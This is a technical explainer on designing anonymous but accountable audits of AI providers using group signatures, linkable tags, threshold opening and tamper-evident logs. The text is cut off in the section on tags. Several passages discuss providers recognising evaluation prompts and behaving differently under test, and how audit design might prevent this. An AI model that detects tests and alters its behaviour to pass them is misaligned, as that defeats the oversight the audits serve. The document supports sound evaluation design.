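# Anonymous but accountable audits of AI providers: group signatures, linkable tokens and audit logs

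## Why hide the provider's name, and who takes part

In an anonymous but accountable audit of AI providers (companies that serve AI models to customers), an auditor scores answers from several providers' models without knowing which provider produced which answer. A separate authority can still identify a provider that misbehaves. The main tool is the group signature, a cryptographic signature that proves some enrolled member of a group signed a message without showing which member. The main parts of such an audit exist separately, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a system that combines them for AI providers. The full system is therefore still a design and has to be judged from its parts.

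### What an auditor does with a name

In most external audits of AI, the auditor knows which company it is examining because that company hired it. In December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes auditors as typically for-profit firms that depend on fees from the companies they examine, and calls this a serious conflict of interest.

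Auditors may also have reason to fear providers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety commitments of 12 providers, and all 12 scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators work under voluntary agreements, so a provider that dislikes the terms can withdraw without penalty.

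Hiding the provider's name would not solve all of this. If a provider pays its auditor directly, the auditor knows who its client is, even if the signatures hide the name. Anonymity can help only if the money comes from a common pool or a public body and the auditor tests several providers at once.

Two experiments, both with language models as judges, bear on whether a known name also earns higher scores. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) stored three models' answers to 58 questions and had seven models score them twice, once blind and once with the name of the model that wrote them. No model scored its own answers. Since the answers stayed the same, a consistent shift in score should come from the name. On factual questions the shift was negligible. On questions about the geopolitics of computer chips, GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M's answers 7.00 points higher when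 they were named (p = 0.0249, the chance of so large a gap if names made no difference), and Qwen3 32B scored them 5.20 points higher (p = 0.0426).

This is the right experiment for the question, but the evidence is thin. Excluding self-pairings, seven judges and three authors make 18 combinations. Two of the 18 have p-values below 0.05 on the subjective questions, and one does on the factual questions. Chance alone would produce about one in each set, so the results are only a hint of name bias on political topics.

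Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report much larger numbers in *TRUST*, which describes a framework for spreading the checking of a model's reasoning over many auditors. To test for bias, they collected reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that a model writes out) from DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and GPT-OSS-20B on 200 questions in four domains. Their bias score is the rate at which a model approves its own traces minus the rate at which it approves the other model's. As a single auditor, GPT-OSS-20B scored +44.4, which they read as favouritism, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored -11.3, which they read as excessive self-criticism. They write that the framework removes the bias.

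It is hard to credit anonymity with that result. TRUST hid the source of each trace, but it also cut the traces into small segments and pooled the votes of several kinds of auditor, and the experiment didn't test these features separately. The bias scores may also reflect the quality of the traces. Both GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek approved GPT-OSS traces more often, which could be because GPT-OSS-20B, much the larger model, wrote better ones. The results give a dash for TRUST's bias, not a measured zero, and they give the same mark for Qwen-7B, which had no traces of its own to favour. The judge that scored as most biased was also the most accurate, at 60.9%, against 34.1% for TRUST and between 16.9% and 30.5% for simpler voting schemes. Pardasani and Singh's method, with many more questions, would be a better basis for justifying anonymous audits on grounds of bias.

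The conflicts of interest are better documented than the bias, and are probably the stronger reason to hide names. But if an audit had no names at all, no one could be punished. *Mutual Accountability Layer* (Daza, Haque et al., 2021) describes the general problem: tools that make users anonymous also stop a platform from holding them accountable, and the usual compromise is a manager who can remove the anonymity but may abuse that power. Customers also need names, because data-retention terms and supply-chain risk depend on who is serving the model, as *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) points out. Some platforms already offer models from undisclosed providers. The name therefore has to stay recoverable, but not by the auditor, and preferably not by any one party.

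### Hiding the tests as well

Hiding the provider's name from the auditor protects the verdict from being influenced by the auditor's interests. A provider that recognises a test can also act in its own interest. Preventing that requires hiding the auditor's tests from the provider, which is a separate problem that needs different tools.

Bucknall and colleagues make the fullest case for protecting both sides' information, which they call mutual privacy. A privacy problem arises when an evaluator needs information that a model owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. Owners want to protect model weights, architecture, training methods, datasets, sampling procedures and the details of safeguards, and sometimes the exact version of the model. Evaluators want to protect their test questions, because questions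 that leak into training data no longer measure how well a model generalises, and because some contain security-sensitive material. They may also want to protect the scoring method. Owners want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed bounds, but the obvious way to get it is to watch the testing, which exposes the questions.

They draw an analogy with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official test, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such elaborate detection, because evaluators usually send their prompts through an interface that the developer runs, and the developer usually knows when a test is under way. Some developers offer "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify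 it.

Bucknall and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that evaluators should work in the open so that outsiders can check their quality. They answer that an accreditation body could check this instead, and that the level of secrecy could depend on how sensitive the test is. The second is that owners know their models best and can help. Anthropic said after one such audit that it could have helped the evaluator find more if it had known the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would bring most of the same benefit, though evaluators would have to rediscover some of what the owner already knows.

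That second reply does not apply to an anonymous audit. Their list of things owners want to hide does not include the provider's name, and much of what they want evaluators to receive (architecture, training data, the model's internals) could reveal it. An auditor who must not learn the name also cannot call the engineers. Anonymous audits are therefore more or less limited to prompts and answers. This is a real drawback, and a serious one for people who think good evaluation needs access to a model's internals.

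### The parties and one audit from start to finish

One solution Bucknall and colleagues suggest is a neutral intermediary that can see the whole evaluation. The anonymous audit splits the intermediary's job among several parties, so none of them has to see everything.

| Party | Task | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Serves the model and signs each audited answer | The prompts it receives |
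| Auditor | Sends the test prompts and scores the answers | Answers and signatures, without names |
| Issuer | Checks each provider's legal identity and enrols it in the group | The membership list |
| Opener | Holds one share of the key that recovers names | Nothing alone; a name once enough openers act together |
| Relay | Carries prompts and answers between auditor and providers | Network addresses, and so which provider answered |

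The relay resembles services that hide customers from AI companies. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) models a trusted proxy that strips or obscures the network address, identity and timing of each prompt, and defines the anonymity set as the proxy's users. The relay instead hides providers, so its anonymity set consists of the providers that could have produced a particular answer, given everything an observer knows.

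In an example audit, 12 providers each receive 1,000 test prompts over a three-month period, and any three of five openers can together recover a provider's name. The issuer checks the legal identity of all 12 companies and enrols them, after which each holds a secret signing key. The auditor sends its prompts to a relay, which forwards them to the providers and returns the answers without the providers' network addresses. Each answer comes with a token made up of a group signature and a tag. The tag is a value that stays the same on all of one provider's tokens for the period. The auditor verifies all 12,000 tokens and uses the tags to sort the answers into 12 unnamed sets of 1,000.

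The auditor then scores each pile of answers. Suppose one provider gave usable instructions for a weapon in 140 of its 1,000 answers, when the rules allow 10. The auditor enters the verdict and the tokens behind it in the audit log, an append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes, and asks the five openers to reveal the provider's name. Three of them agree that the evidence meets the rules for doing so, and together they recover the name. They log the opening, and a regulator fines the company. The other 11 providers stay unnamed, and everyone's tags change the next quarter, so nobody can use them to track a provider from one quarter to the next.

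For this to work, the design has to meet five requirements:

- Anonymity: an auditor holding all 12,000 tokens should do no better than guess which provider is behind a pile. With a full anonymity set that means a one in 12 chance.
- Linking within a period: the auditor must recognise that 1,000 tokens come from one provider. Otherwise it could only score the industry as a whole, and a provider could scatter its bad answers over several apparent identities.
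- Opening: three openers must be able to recover the name from any valid token, whether or not the provider cooperates.
- No framing: nobody may produce a token that opens to an innocent provider, even if the issuer, the openers and the other 11 providers all work together.
- A complete record: the log must hold every test, token, verdict and opening, including the ones that embarrass somebody.

Most of this is familiar to cryptographers. *CACTI* (2020), a proposal for sparing web users captchas, lists the standard properties of group signatures, including traceability (opening) and exculpability (no framing). It also lists unlinkability, meaning that nobody can tell whether two signatures share a signer, which the audit deliberately gives up within each period. As *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) notes, opening one signature in a linkable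 scheme effectively identifies the signer of all the linked ones, so a single opening in the example identifies the signer of 1,000 answers. The complete record is missing from the standard list because a signature is evidence only of what somebody signed, so no signature scheme can show that nothing was left out.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing one letter of the input gives an unrecognisably different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If the log holds the hash of an answer, anyone who later receives the answer can check that it is the original.

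A commitment lets an auditor fix a vote before revealing it. To commit to a vote v, the auditor picks a random number r, called a salt, and publishes c = Hash(v ‖ r), where ‖ means joining the two end to end. Later the auditor reveals v and r, and anyone can recompute c. Without the salt, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail", the only possible votes, and see which one matched. Huang, Tan and colleagues gave this formula in a longer 2026 version of *TRUST*, where it keeps auditors from copying each other's votes. Pardasani and Singh use a commitment to fix a judge's score before the author's name is revealed, and an anonymous audit needs the same order. The commitment proves when the judge fixed the score, but a judge who had learned the name some other way could still have used it.

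A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact message. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) proposes that providers sign their systems' predictions, so that they cannot quietly change a model after a complaint and deny the earlier output. It acknowledges that a provider could still sign a new model's output with the old model's key. An ordinary signature identifies its signer because each public key belongs to one signer, but a group signature gives the verifier one public key for all 12 providers.

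In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In the audit, each token can include the provider's identity encrypted under the openers' public key. The encrypted identity looks like random data to the auditor.

A dishonest provider could encrypt random data or a rival's name instead of its own identity. To prevent this, the provider must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that the encrypted identity is the provider's own and that the issuer enrolled it, without showing which member it is. The article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes another use of these proofs in AI auditing, in which model owners prove statistical properties of a training dataset without handing over the data.

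A threshold scheme splits a private key so that a set number of holders must act together to use it. If three of five openers are required, one classic method picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each opener a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three openers can recover the key. With only two points, every value of the key remains equally possible. Real systems use modular arithmetic and usually let the openers decrypt together without ever assembling the key in one place. An opening can still go ahead if two openers are ill or refuse, but two corrupt openers can't force one.

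### How close existing systems come

Among AI audit designs, TRUST comes closest. It mixes reasoning traces from several providers into batches, so that auditors cannot tell who submitted which. This anonymity depends on procedure, since whoever assembles a batch presumably knows what went into it. The published design also has no way to open a trace to reveal its provider. In the 2026 version, Huang and colleagues include the interface of the program that runs the audits, which has a function for fining an auditor but none for naming or fining a provider. They also sketch a blind leaderboard, where providers register a model, put down a deposit and receive scores from auditors who do not know whose model they are grading. That comes closer, but a leaderboard eventually attaches a name to every score, including the good ones, rather than naming only the provider that misbehaved.

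Other papers on AI services each supply one part of an anonymous but accountable audit. *AEX* (2026) attaches signed attestations to the answers of hosted language models but includes no way to keep the provider anonymous. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tamper-evident record of how developers build and run a model. Mao and Liao (2024) hide customers from the AI company with blind signatures, which a signer issues without seeing what it signs.

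Designs outside AI services combine anonymity and accountability better. *SEPAR* (2020), a design for regulating crowdwork, makes the platforms themselves members of a group with group-signature keys, and a dispute can lead to an opening, which reveals the platform that signed. This is a precedent for having companies as the anonymous members. *VeilAudit* (Qiao, Dong and Gondal, 2025) lets an auditor link one cryptocurrency user's actions across blockchains without learning the user's main wallet address, which a committee with a threshold key can reveal.

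The closest match is *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026), a system for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant has an anonymous credential from an issuer and a pseudonym that changes every training round, much like the tag. If a participant submits twice or fails a validity check, one committee computes a stable handle that links its faults to each other but not to a name. A second committee can help identify the participant only after the public log holds a set number of linked faults. Checking a submission takes about 3 milliseconds, so at that rate checking the example's 12,000 tokens would take about 36 seconds.

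Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but the assumptions are harder to meet. Mishra and colleagues assume that the issuer and the log are honest, and they leave hiding network addresses to someone else. The faults they deal with are also easy to check. Anyone can spot a duplicate submission by comparing the public records, and the validity check is a fixed calculation of whether an update exceeds a size limit. Whether an AI model's answer was dangerous is often a matter of judgement, so the openers in an AI audit would have to decide whether the auditor's verdict is sound enough to justify revealing the company's name.

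## Group signatures: proving membership without giving a name

A group signature scheme gives each member a different private key but has a single public key for the whole group. It would be simpler to give all 12 providers the same private key. The auditor could still check that one of them had signed an answer, but nobody could tell which, so a provider could sign dangerous answers all quarter without consequence. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991, with a single manager in charge of the group, as Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi recount in *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003).

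A single manager would be a poor choice for an audit because, if corrupt, it could both enrol fake providers and unmask real ones. *Foundations of Group Signatures: The Case of Dynamic Groups* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2005) models groups that members can join over time, and divides the manager's job between an issuer, who enrols members, and an opener, who traces signatures. Jens Groth's *Fully Anonymous Group Signatures Without Random Oracles* (2007) explains that neither can do the other's job.

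### The procedures

| Procedure | Who runs it | What it does in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Issuer and openers | Creates the issuer's secret key, the openers' secret key and one public key for the group |
| Join | A provider together with the issuer | Gives the provider a signing key and enters it in a register under its legal name |
| Sign | A provider | Produces a signature on a message |
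| Verify | Anyone | Accepts or rejects a signature, using only the group's public key |
| Open | Enough openers acting together | Recovers the signer's name, with a proof that the name is right |
| Judge | Anyone | Checks the openers' proof |

*On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* (2012), by Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, restates the 2005 model. In the restated model, each member also generates an ordinary key pair before joining. In the audit, this would be the company's signing key, which the public already associates with its name.

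The Judge procedure limits how far anyone has to trust the openers. Without it, a regulator would have to take their word for which company wrote the 140 dangerous answers in the example. In *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025), by Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, the issuer and the opener also generate their keys separately. An audit should do the same, because a setup procedure that outputs everyone's secrets at once needs somebody trustworthy to run it.

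### Security as a set of games

Before 2003, cryptographers had a long list of overlapping requirements for group signatures, few of them precise. Bellare and his co-authors quote one version of the anonymity requirement, that identifying the signer is "computationally hard for everyone but the group manager". They point out that this leaves open whether an attacker can ask for other signatures to be opened, or can rule out some signers in advance. They replaced the list with games, each of which specifies the attacker's keys and powers and what counts as winning. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker wins with more than negligible advantage.

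In the anonymity game, the attacker chooses two members and a message, receives a signature from one of them, and guesses which member signed. The attacker should do no better than chance, even with every member's secret key and the ability to have any other signature opened. In the 2005 model, the attacker also holds the issuer's key. An auditor who bribed the issuer and ten of the 12 providers should therefore be unable to tell the other two apart. The auditor in the example sees 1,000 signatures from each provider, while the game has only one signature, but Bellare and colleagues show that a scheme secure for one is also secure for many.

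This definition is too strong for an audit with tags. The tag depends on the provider's secret key, so anyone who stole the key could recompute the tag and identify that provider's tokens. The audit can therefore promise anonymity only to providers whose keys stay secret.

In the traceability game, the attacker has the opening key and the keys of all the colluding members. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature that the opener cannot trace to any of those members. The 2005 version requires an honest issuer, because a corrupt one could enrol a member who does not exist.

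In the definition of non-frameability, the attacker controls both the issuer and the opener. It wins if it produces a valid signature and an accepted opening proof that names an honest member who never signed the message. Providers should care about this property most, and a good scheme achieves it without anyone having to trust the issuer or the opener.

Sakai and colleagues later introduced opening soundness after noticing that the 2005 definitions protect an honest member from blame for other people's signatures but do not stop a dishonest member from claiming an honest member's signature. In an anonymous auction, a losing bidder could "prove" that the winning bid was its own. They also describe proxy confession, in which the real signer pays or intimidates another member into taking the blame. Proxy confession is the main worry in an audit, because a large provider facing a fine might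 find a small one willing to take the blame for the 140 answers. Sakai and colleagues showed that Groth's scheme allows such forged claims, and repaired it without new assumptions. Full opening soundness means that nobody, even with the opener's key, can produce accepted openings that attribute one signature to two different members.

The definitions still have gaps. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025), in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, built a scheme that satisfies definitions in the 2005 style but lets a malicious opener make valid signatures that belong to no enrolled member, even when the issuer is honest. They propose three further properties to tie together joining, signing and opening. Their counterexample doesn't show that schemes in use have this flaw.

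An audit also has an advantage here because its group is small and its membership need not be secret. If the issuer publishes all 12 register entries, each signed by the company it lists, anyone can count them. A token that opens to an identity outside the register would then implicate the issuer or the openers, not any provider.

### A credential only the issuer can make

Bellare and colleagues gave a general recipe for group signatures. The manager certifies an ordinary signing key for each member. To sign a message, the member signs it with that key, encrypts the signature, the certificate and the member's identity to the manager, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are correct. They described the result as showing that such schemes can exist, not as a practical scheme.

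*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) made group signatures practical. One intended application was a US project in which cars would broadcast signed safety messages, such as braking alerts, without revealing whose car sent them. Each signature could be at most 250 bytes long.

The scheme uses two mathematical groups, G₁ and G₂, with public elements g₁ and g₂. A group here is a large set of elements with a rule for multiplying them. Given an element g and a number a, anyone can compute g^a quickly. Recovering a from g^a is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it in a well-chosen group. The scheme also uses a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each group and satisfies e(g₁^a, g₂^b) = e(g₁, g₂)^(ab). The pairing lets a verifier check how two hidden exponents multiply without learning either.

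The issuer picks a secret number γ and publishes w = g₂^γ. To enrol a member, it picks a random number x and computes

A = g₁^(1/(γ+x)).

The pair (A, x) is the member's credential. Anyone who saw the pair could check it with

e(A, w·g₂^x) = e(g₁, g₂).

This works because w·g₂^x equals g₂^(γ+x), so the exponents γ+x and 1/(γ+x) cancel. The issuer can make these pairs because it knows γ. The strong Diffie–Hellman assumption is, roughly, that nobody else can, even after seeing g₂ raised to γ, γ² and so on up to γ^q. In the security proof, q is one more than the number of members, so a group of 12 needs the assumption only for q = 13. A larger q gives an attacker more of these values, so a small group relies on a weaker assumption.

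### Stopping the issuer from signing as a provider

In this basic version, the issuer has seen every member's credential, so it could sign as any provider, and the openers would then name that provider in good faith. A guilty provider could also disown an embarrassing token by claiming that the issuer signed it.

Boneh and colleagues sketch a fix in which each member contributes a secret that the issuer never sees. Adapted to the audit, the provider picks a secret number s and computes S = h₁^s, where h₁ is another public element of G₁. It sends S to the issuer, which returns x and

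A = (g₁·S)^(1/(γ+x)) = (g₁·h₁^s)^(1/(γ+x)).

The issuer needs only S for this calculation. The provider checks that e(A, w·g₂^x) = e(g₁·S, g₂), so that it can detect a malformed credential from the issuer.

The provider then registers S under its legal name. It has to sign S with its company key so that a corrupt issuer can't register its own value under the provider's name. It also has to prove that it knows s. Otherwise it could register a copy of a rival's S, and the rival's tokens would open to two names. The register should still reject duplicates, because two companies could agree to share a secret.

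To frame a provider, the issuer would need to know s, because every signature requires proof of knowing it. The issuer knows γ, x, A and S, and can make any number of credentials for S, but getting s from S means solving a discrete logarithm. The openers can't help, since decrypting a token gives them only S, which is already public.

### Proving knowledge of a secret

Claus Schnorr's protocol lets a provider convince a verifier that it knows the exponent s in S = h₁^s. The provider picks a random number k and sends R = h₁^k. The verifier replies with a random challenge c. The provider answers with z = k + c·s, and the verifier checks that h₁^z = R·S^c.

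A small example uses multiplication modulo 23 and h₁ = 2. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents are counted modulo 11. If s = 7, then S = 2^7 = 13. The provider picks k = 4 and sends R = 2^4 = 16. The verifier sends c = 3, and the provider answers with 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The verifier then checks that 2^3 and 16·13^3 both equal 8 modulo 23.

A provider that could answer two different challenges for the same R could subtract one answer from the other and solve for s, so being able to answer means knowing s. The exchange reveals nothing about s, because anyone could fake a transcript by choosing c and z first and then computing the R that fits. But if a provider's faulty software used the same k for two tokens, the auditor could do the same subtraction and learn s.

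The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for a live verifier. The provider computes c as a hash of R, the public values and a message. The hash keeps the provider from choosing a convenient c and ties the proof to that one message, which makes the proof a signature. Quispe and colleagues describe the same conversion for more complicated statements, and group signatures are made this way.

### Signing one answer

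To sign an answer, the provider encrypts S to the openers and proves that it holds a credential for the same S. The openers' public key is three elements u, v and h of G₁. Their secret key is two numbers ξ₁ and ξ₂ with u^ξ₁ = v^ξ₂ = h.

1. The provider picks random numbers α and β and encrypts S as T₁ = u^α, T₂ = v^β and T₃ = S·h^(α+β).
2. It picks a random number r other than zero and disguises its credential as A′ = A^r and B = (g₁·S)^r / A′^x.
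3. It proves that it knows values of s, x, r, α and β for which T₁ = u^α, T₂ = v^β, T₃ = h₁^s·h^(α+β) and g₁·h₁^s = B^(1/r)·A′^(x/r). The challenge is a hash of the message and all these public values.
4. It outputs A′, B, T₁, T₂, T₃, the challenge and the five responses.

The auditor checks the proof, that A′ is not the group's identity element, and that e(A′, w) = e(B, g₂). The pairing check shows that B = A′^γ. The last equation in step 3 then amounts to A^(γ+x) = g₁·h₁^s, which is the definition of a valid credential. The same s appears in that equation and in T₃, so a provider can't use its own credential while encrypting a rival's S.

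Boneh and colleagues instead encrypt A, and the opener looks it up in a list of members. Encrypting S is better for the audit because the company itself has signed S, so nobody has to trust the issuer's list. The disguise in step 2 comes from later work on this type of credential and assumes a modern pairing, where nobody can efficiently turn elements of G₂ into elements of G₁. On the older curves of the 2004 scheme, an outsider could turn w into g₁^γ and pass the checks with 1/r set to zero, so the signer would also have to prove that 1/r isn't zero.

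The encryption needs random numbers for the same reason a commitment needs a salt. Without them, the auditor could encrypt all 12 registered values of S and see which one matched.

The proof that the encrypted identity is genuine is also essential, as an attack on the messaging app Signal shows. *Orca*, by Tyagi, Len and colleagues, examines Signal's "sealed sender" feature, in which senders encrypt their identity to the recipient and the platform cannot check it. A malicious sender can put random data where the identity should be. The recipient's phone rejects the message only after processing it, and nobody learns whom to block. In the paper's test, one such message every ten seconds drained a phone's battery nine times as fast as normal. In an audit without the proof, a provider could similarly give dangerous answers with signatures that identify nobody when opened.

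The openers open a token by computing T₃/(T₁^ξ₁·T₂^ξ₂), which equals S. Each encrypted identity has exactly one decryption, so the openers cannot honestly prove two different results. As long as no two companies share an S, a small provider cannot claim a large provider's token as its own.

Boneh and colleagues prove anonymity only against an attacker who never sees the result of an opening, which they consider reasonable because access to opening will probably be carefully controlled. In the audit, however, the auditor requests openings and the results go in the log, so the audit seems to need the stronger definition of anonymity from Bellare and colleagues. They found that meeting it requires encryption that stays secure when the attacker can have other messages decrypted. Using such encryption would fix the weakness but make the token somewhat longer.

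### What the signature has to cover

If the signed message were just the answer, a provider could produce a harmless answer once and attach the same token to it whenever that suited. The message should contain four items:

- A hash of the prompt. Otherwise a provider could later claim that its alarming answer was a reply to a different and innocent question.
- A hash of the answer, so that the relay cannot swap or edit the text on its way to the auditor.
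- The audit period. This ties the token to the right tag and stops anyone from submitting last quarter's answers again.
- A fresh challenge, meaning a random number that the auditor picks for each request.

The challenge shows that the provider signed after the auditor asked. It also has to differ between providers that receive the same prompt, because otherwise a dishonest relay could pass off one provider's good answer as another's and the token would still verify. If each request has its own challenge, the auditor can tell that a copied token belongs to a different request. The auditor can also salt the prompt hash with the challenge, which keeps readers of a public log from testing guesses about the secret prompts as long as the challenge stays secret too.

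If only test prompts arrive with a challenge, however, the provider can tell which prompts are tests. To prevent this, ordinary customer requests would also have to include challenges and receive signatures, which would require far more signatures than the audit's own 12,000.

### Ring signatures and blind tokens

Ring signatures need no issuer. The signer combines its own public key with other people's, without asking them, and proves that it holds the private key for one key in the set. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* describes their anonymity as unconditional, with no possibility of opening, and suited to whistleblowing. Linkable versions show when two signatures come from the same signer, but the signatures grow in proportion to the size of the set. With 12 providers, the length would hardly matter. A ring of providers would also be easier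 to set up than a group, since there is no issuer to appoint or corrupt.

The obstacle is that ring signatures have no opener, a party who can identify the signer. Quispe and colleagues mention traceable ring signatures, which reveal a signer who votes twice. But this works only for misconduct that the mathematics can detect, such as two signatures on one ballot, so a dangerous answer would not reveal its signer.

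Unlike in a group signature, the signer of a blind signature is the authority, and the holder is the anonymous party. *Blind Multisignatures for Anonymous Tokens with Decentralized Issuance* (Karantaidou, Renawi et al., 2024) gives the two defining properties. Blindness means that even the signer cannot connect a finished signature to the session that produced it. One-more unforgeability means that a user who has completed ℓ sessions cannot end up with ℓ+1 signatures. The paper also reports that companies including Cloudflare, Apple, Google and Facebook are increasingly interested in anonymous tokens, which are in effect blind signatures without a message.

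Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol that reduces how many captchas web users must solve, uses a close relative of blind signatures. Faut, Hesse and colleagues describe it in *Scalable and Fine-Tuned Privacy Pass from Group Verifiable Random Functions* (2025). After a user solves a captcha, the browser picks a random value t, and the browser and the server jointly apply a function that depends on the server's secret key. The browser receives the result, while both t and the result stay hidden from the server. The browser later presents t and the result in place of another captcha. The server can verify the result with its secret key but cannot tell which user solved the original captcha.

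An audit could give each provider 1,000 such tokens per quarter, to be spent one per answer. The auditor would know that each answer came from an enrolled provider, and no provider could exceed its allowance. But even the issuer and all five openers together could not trace the 140 dangerous answers. A provider could also pass its tokens to another company, since they don't depend on a long-term secret. Faut and colleagues partly address these problems by proposing that each member have its own certified key for generating tokens. But their design also has no opener, because they deliberately make it impossible for the group manager to lift anonymity.

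In Privacy Pass, a server that used a different key for each user could recognise them all by their keys, and more than half of the user's computation goes towards ruling this out. The same attack works against a group signature. An issuer could give each provider a different w and tell the auditor which provider received which. The auditor could then identify the signer of any token, because only one of the 12 values would verify it. The providers should therefore compare the public key they received with a single published copy before signing anything.

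The two approaches can also work together. In *Orca*, a sender uses a group signature to start a conversation and receives a batch of one-time tokens for later messages. The platform takes about 200 milliseconds to process the group signature when the recipient has blocked 100 people, while each later message needs only 30 extra bytes and one exponentiation by the sender. Tyagi and colleagues designed the tokens so that the recipient can still learn who sent a message. A similar design might help an audit in which providers sign every customer answer, but the openers would also need a way to trace the tokens.

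### Sizes, speeds and quantum computers

A signature in the 2004 scheme takes 192 bytes, compared with 128 for an ordinary RSA signature of similar security. Signing needs eight exponentiations and no pairings, and verifying needs six exponentiations and one pairing. These figures are for security equivalent to 1024-bit RSA, which is now too weak. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) gives 3072 bits as the US National Security Agency's current recommendation.

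A signature in the scheme with s and S contains five elements of G₁ and six numbers. On BLS12-381, a widely used curve, each element takes 48 bytes and each number takes 32, so a signature would be 432 bytes before adding the tag.

The scheme's security depends on three hardness assumptions and on the random oracle model, in which proofs treat the hash function as if its outputs were perfectly random. Outsiders cannot make credentials if the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, and nobody can frame a member if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Anonymity depends on the Decision Linear assumption that, given u, v, h, u^α and v^β, nobody can tell h^(α+β) from a random element. Groth's 2007 scheme does not need a random oracle, and Sakai and colleagues put its signatures at one or two kilobytes.

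A large quantum computer could solve all three hard problems. Designers of replacements have mostly turned to lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that give rise to problems quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Early lattice group signatures grew in proportion to the number of members. According to *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (2025), the best ones now take a few hundred kilobytes. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures in the Standard Model, Revisited* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls recent schemes nearly practical if one accepts the random oracle, and much less satisfactory otherwise. But *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited* (Delhom, Fouque and colleagues, 2026) says that efficient quantum-safe schemes are still lacking. It proposes a leaner construction with less to hide inside the zero-knowledge proof, but the construction is for groups with fixed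 membership.

*DGSP* (Fadavi, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) uses only hash functions and symmetric encryption, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts, instead of lattices. The scheme supports up to 2^64 signatures and lets members join or leave without a system-wide update. All its basic operations run in under 2 milliseconds, so checking 12,000 tokens would take less than half a minute. A signature takes 17,696 bytes with one common choice of parameters.

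| Scheme | Quantum-safe | One signature | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues, original parameters | No | 192 bytes | 2.3 MB |
| Version with s and S, modern curve | No | 432 bytes | 5.2 MB |
| Fadavi and colleagues | Yes | About 18 KB | 212 MB |
| Lattice scheme at 200 KB per signature | Yes | 200 KB | 2.4 GB |

Even the largest of these would fit on a memory stick, so the complaints about efficiency don't matter for the audit's own tokens. They would matter if providers also had to sign their answers to customers. At 100 million answers a day, a provider would produce 43 gigabytes of signatures daily on a modern curve, or 20 terabytes with 200-kilobyte lattice signatures.

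The harder problem is probably adapting these schemes to audits. With symmetric encryption, whoever can encrypt an identity can also decrypt it, so it is difficult to keep the issuer from opening signatures. Sharing the key among five openers would also require extra cryptography. Members of Fadavi and colleagues' scheme also have to keep fetching new certificates to continue signing. A lattice scheme could use public-key encryption to separate the issuer from the openers, but it would still need tags and threshold opening, which would lengthen an already complicated proof.

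Quantum computers are a more urgent threat to anonymity than to the security of signatures against forgery. The issuer can change schemes before large quantum computers arrive, but anyone can copy the tokens today and decrypt them later. A quantum computer could work out ξ₁ and ξ₂ from the openers' public key and open every token in the log without the openers' help. Providers that were never accused of anything would then have their old scores published under their names. That may be tolerable if it takes 15 years, because few people will care how a long-retired model did on a test, but some providers might reasonably refuse to join if it takes only five.

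## Linking tokens from the same provider

A plain group signature doesn't show whether two answers came from the same provider. Suppose the auditor in the example finds 195 dangerous answers among the 12,000, of which one provider wrote 140 and the other 11 wrote five each. The rules allow 10 per provider, or 120 in all, so the auditor knows that something is wrong, but the total would be about the same if every provider had written 16. To tell the difference, the auditor would have to ask for all 195 tokens to be opened, which would name all 12 companies, including the 11 that had kept within the rules. In *Traceable Signatures*, Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung criticize group signatures in general for this problem, because finding everything that one suspect signed means opening everyone's signatures.

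With a tag, the provider's own secret key determines which pile an answer belongs to. The relay could sort the answers instead, since it knows which provider sent each one, but a relay bribed by the guilty provider could move 130 of the dangerous answers into other piles without the auditor being able to tell.

### Building the tag

The tag is

T = H(period)^s,

where s is the secret number in the provider's credential and H is a hash function whose output is an element of the group G₁. The provider adds one equation to the proof in its signature, showing that the s in the tag is the s in its credential. Otherwise it could invent a new tag for every answer. The tag takes 48 bytes, so a token grows from 432 bytes to 480.

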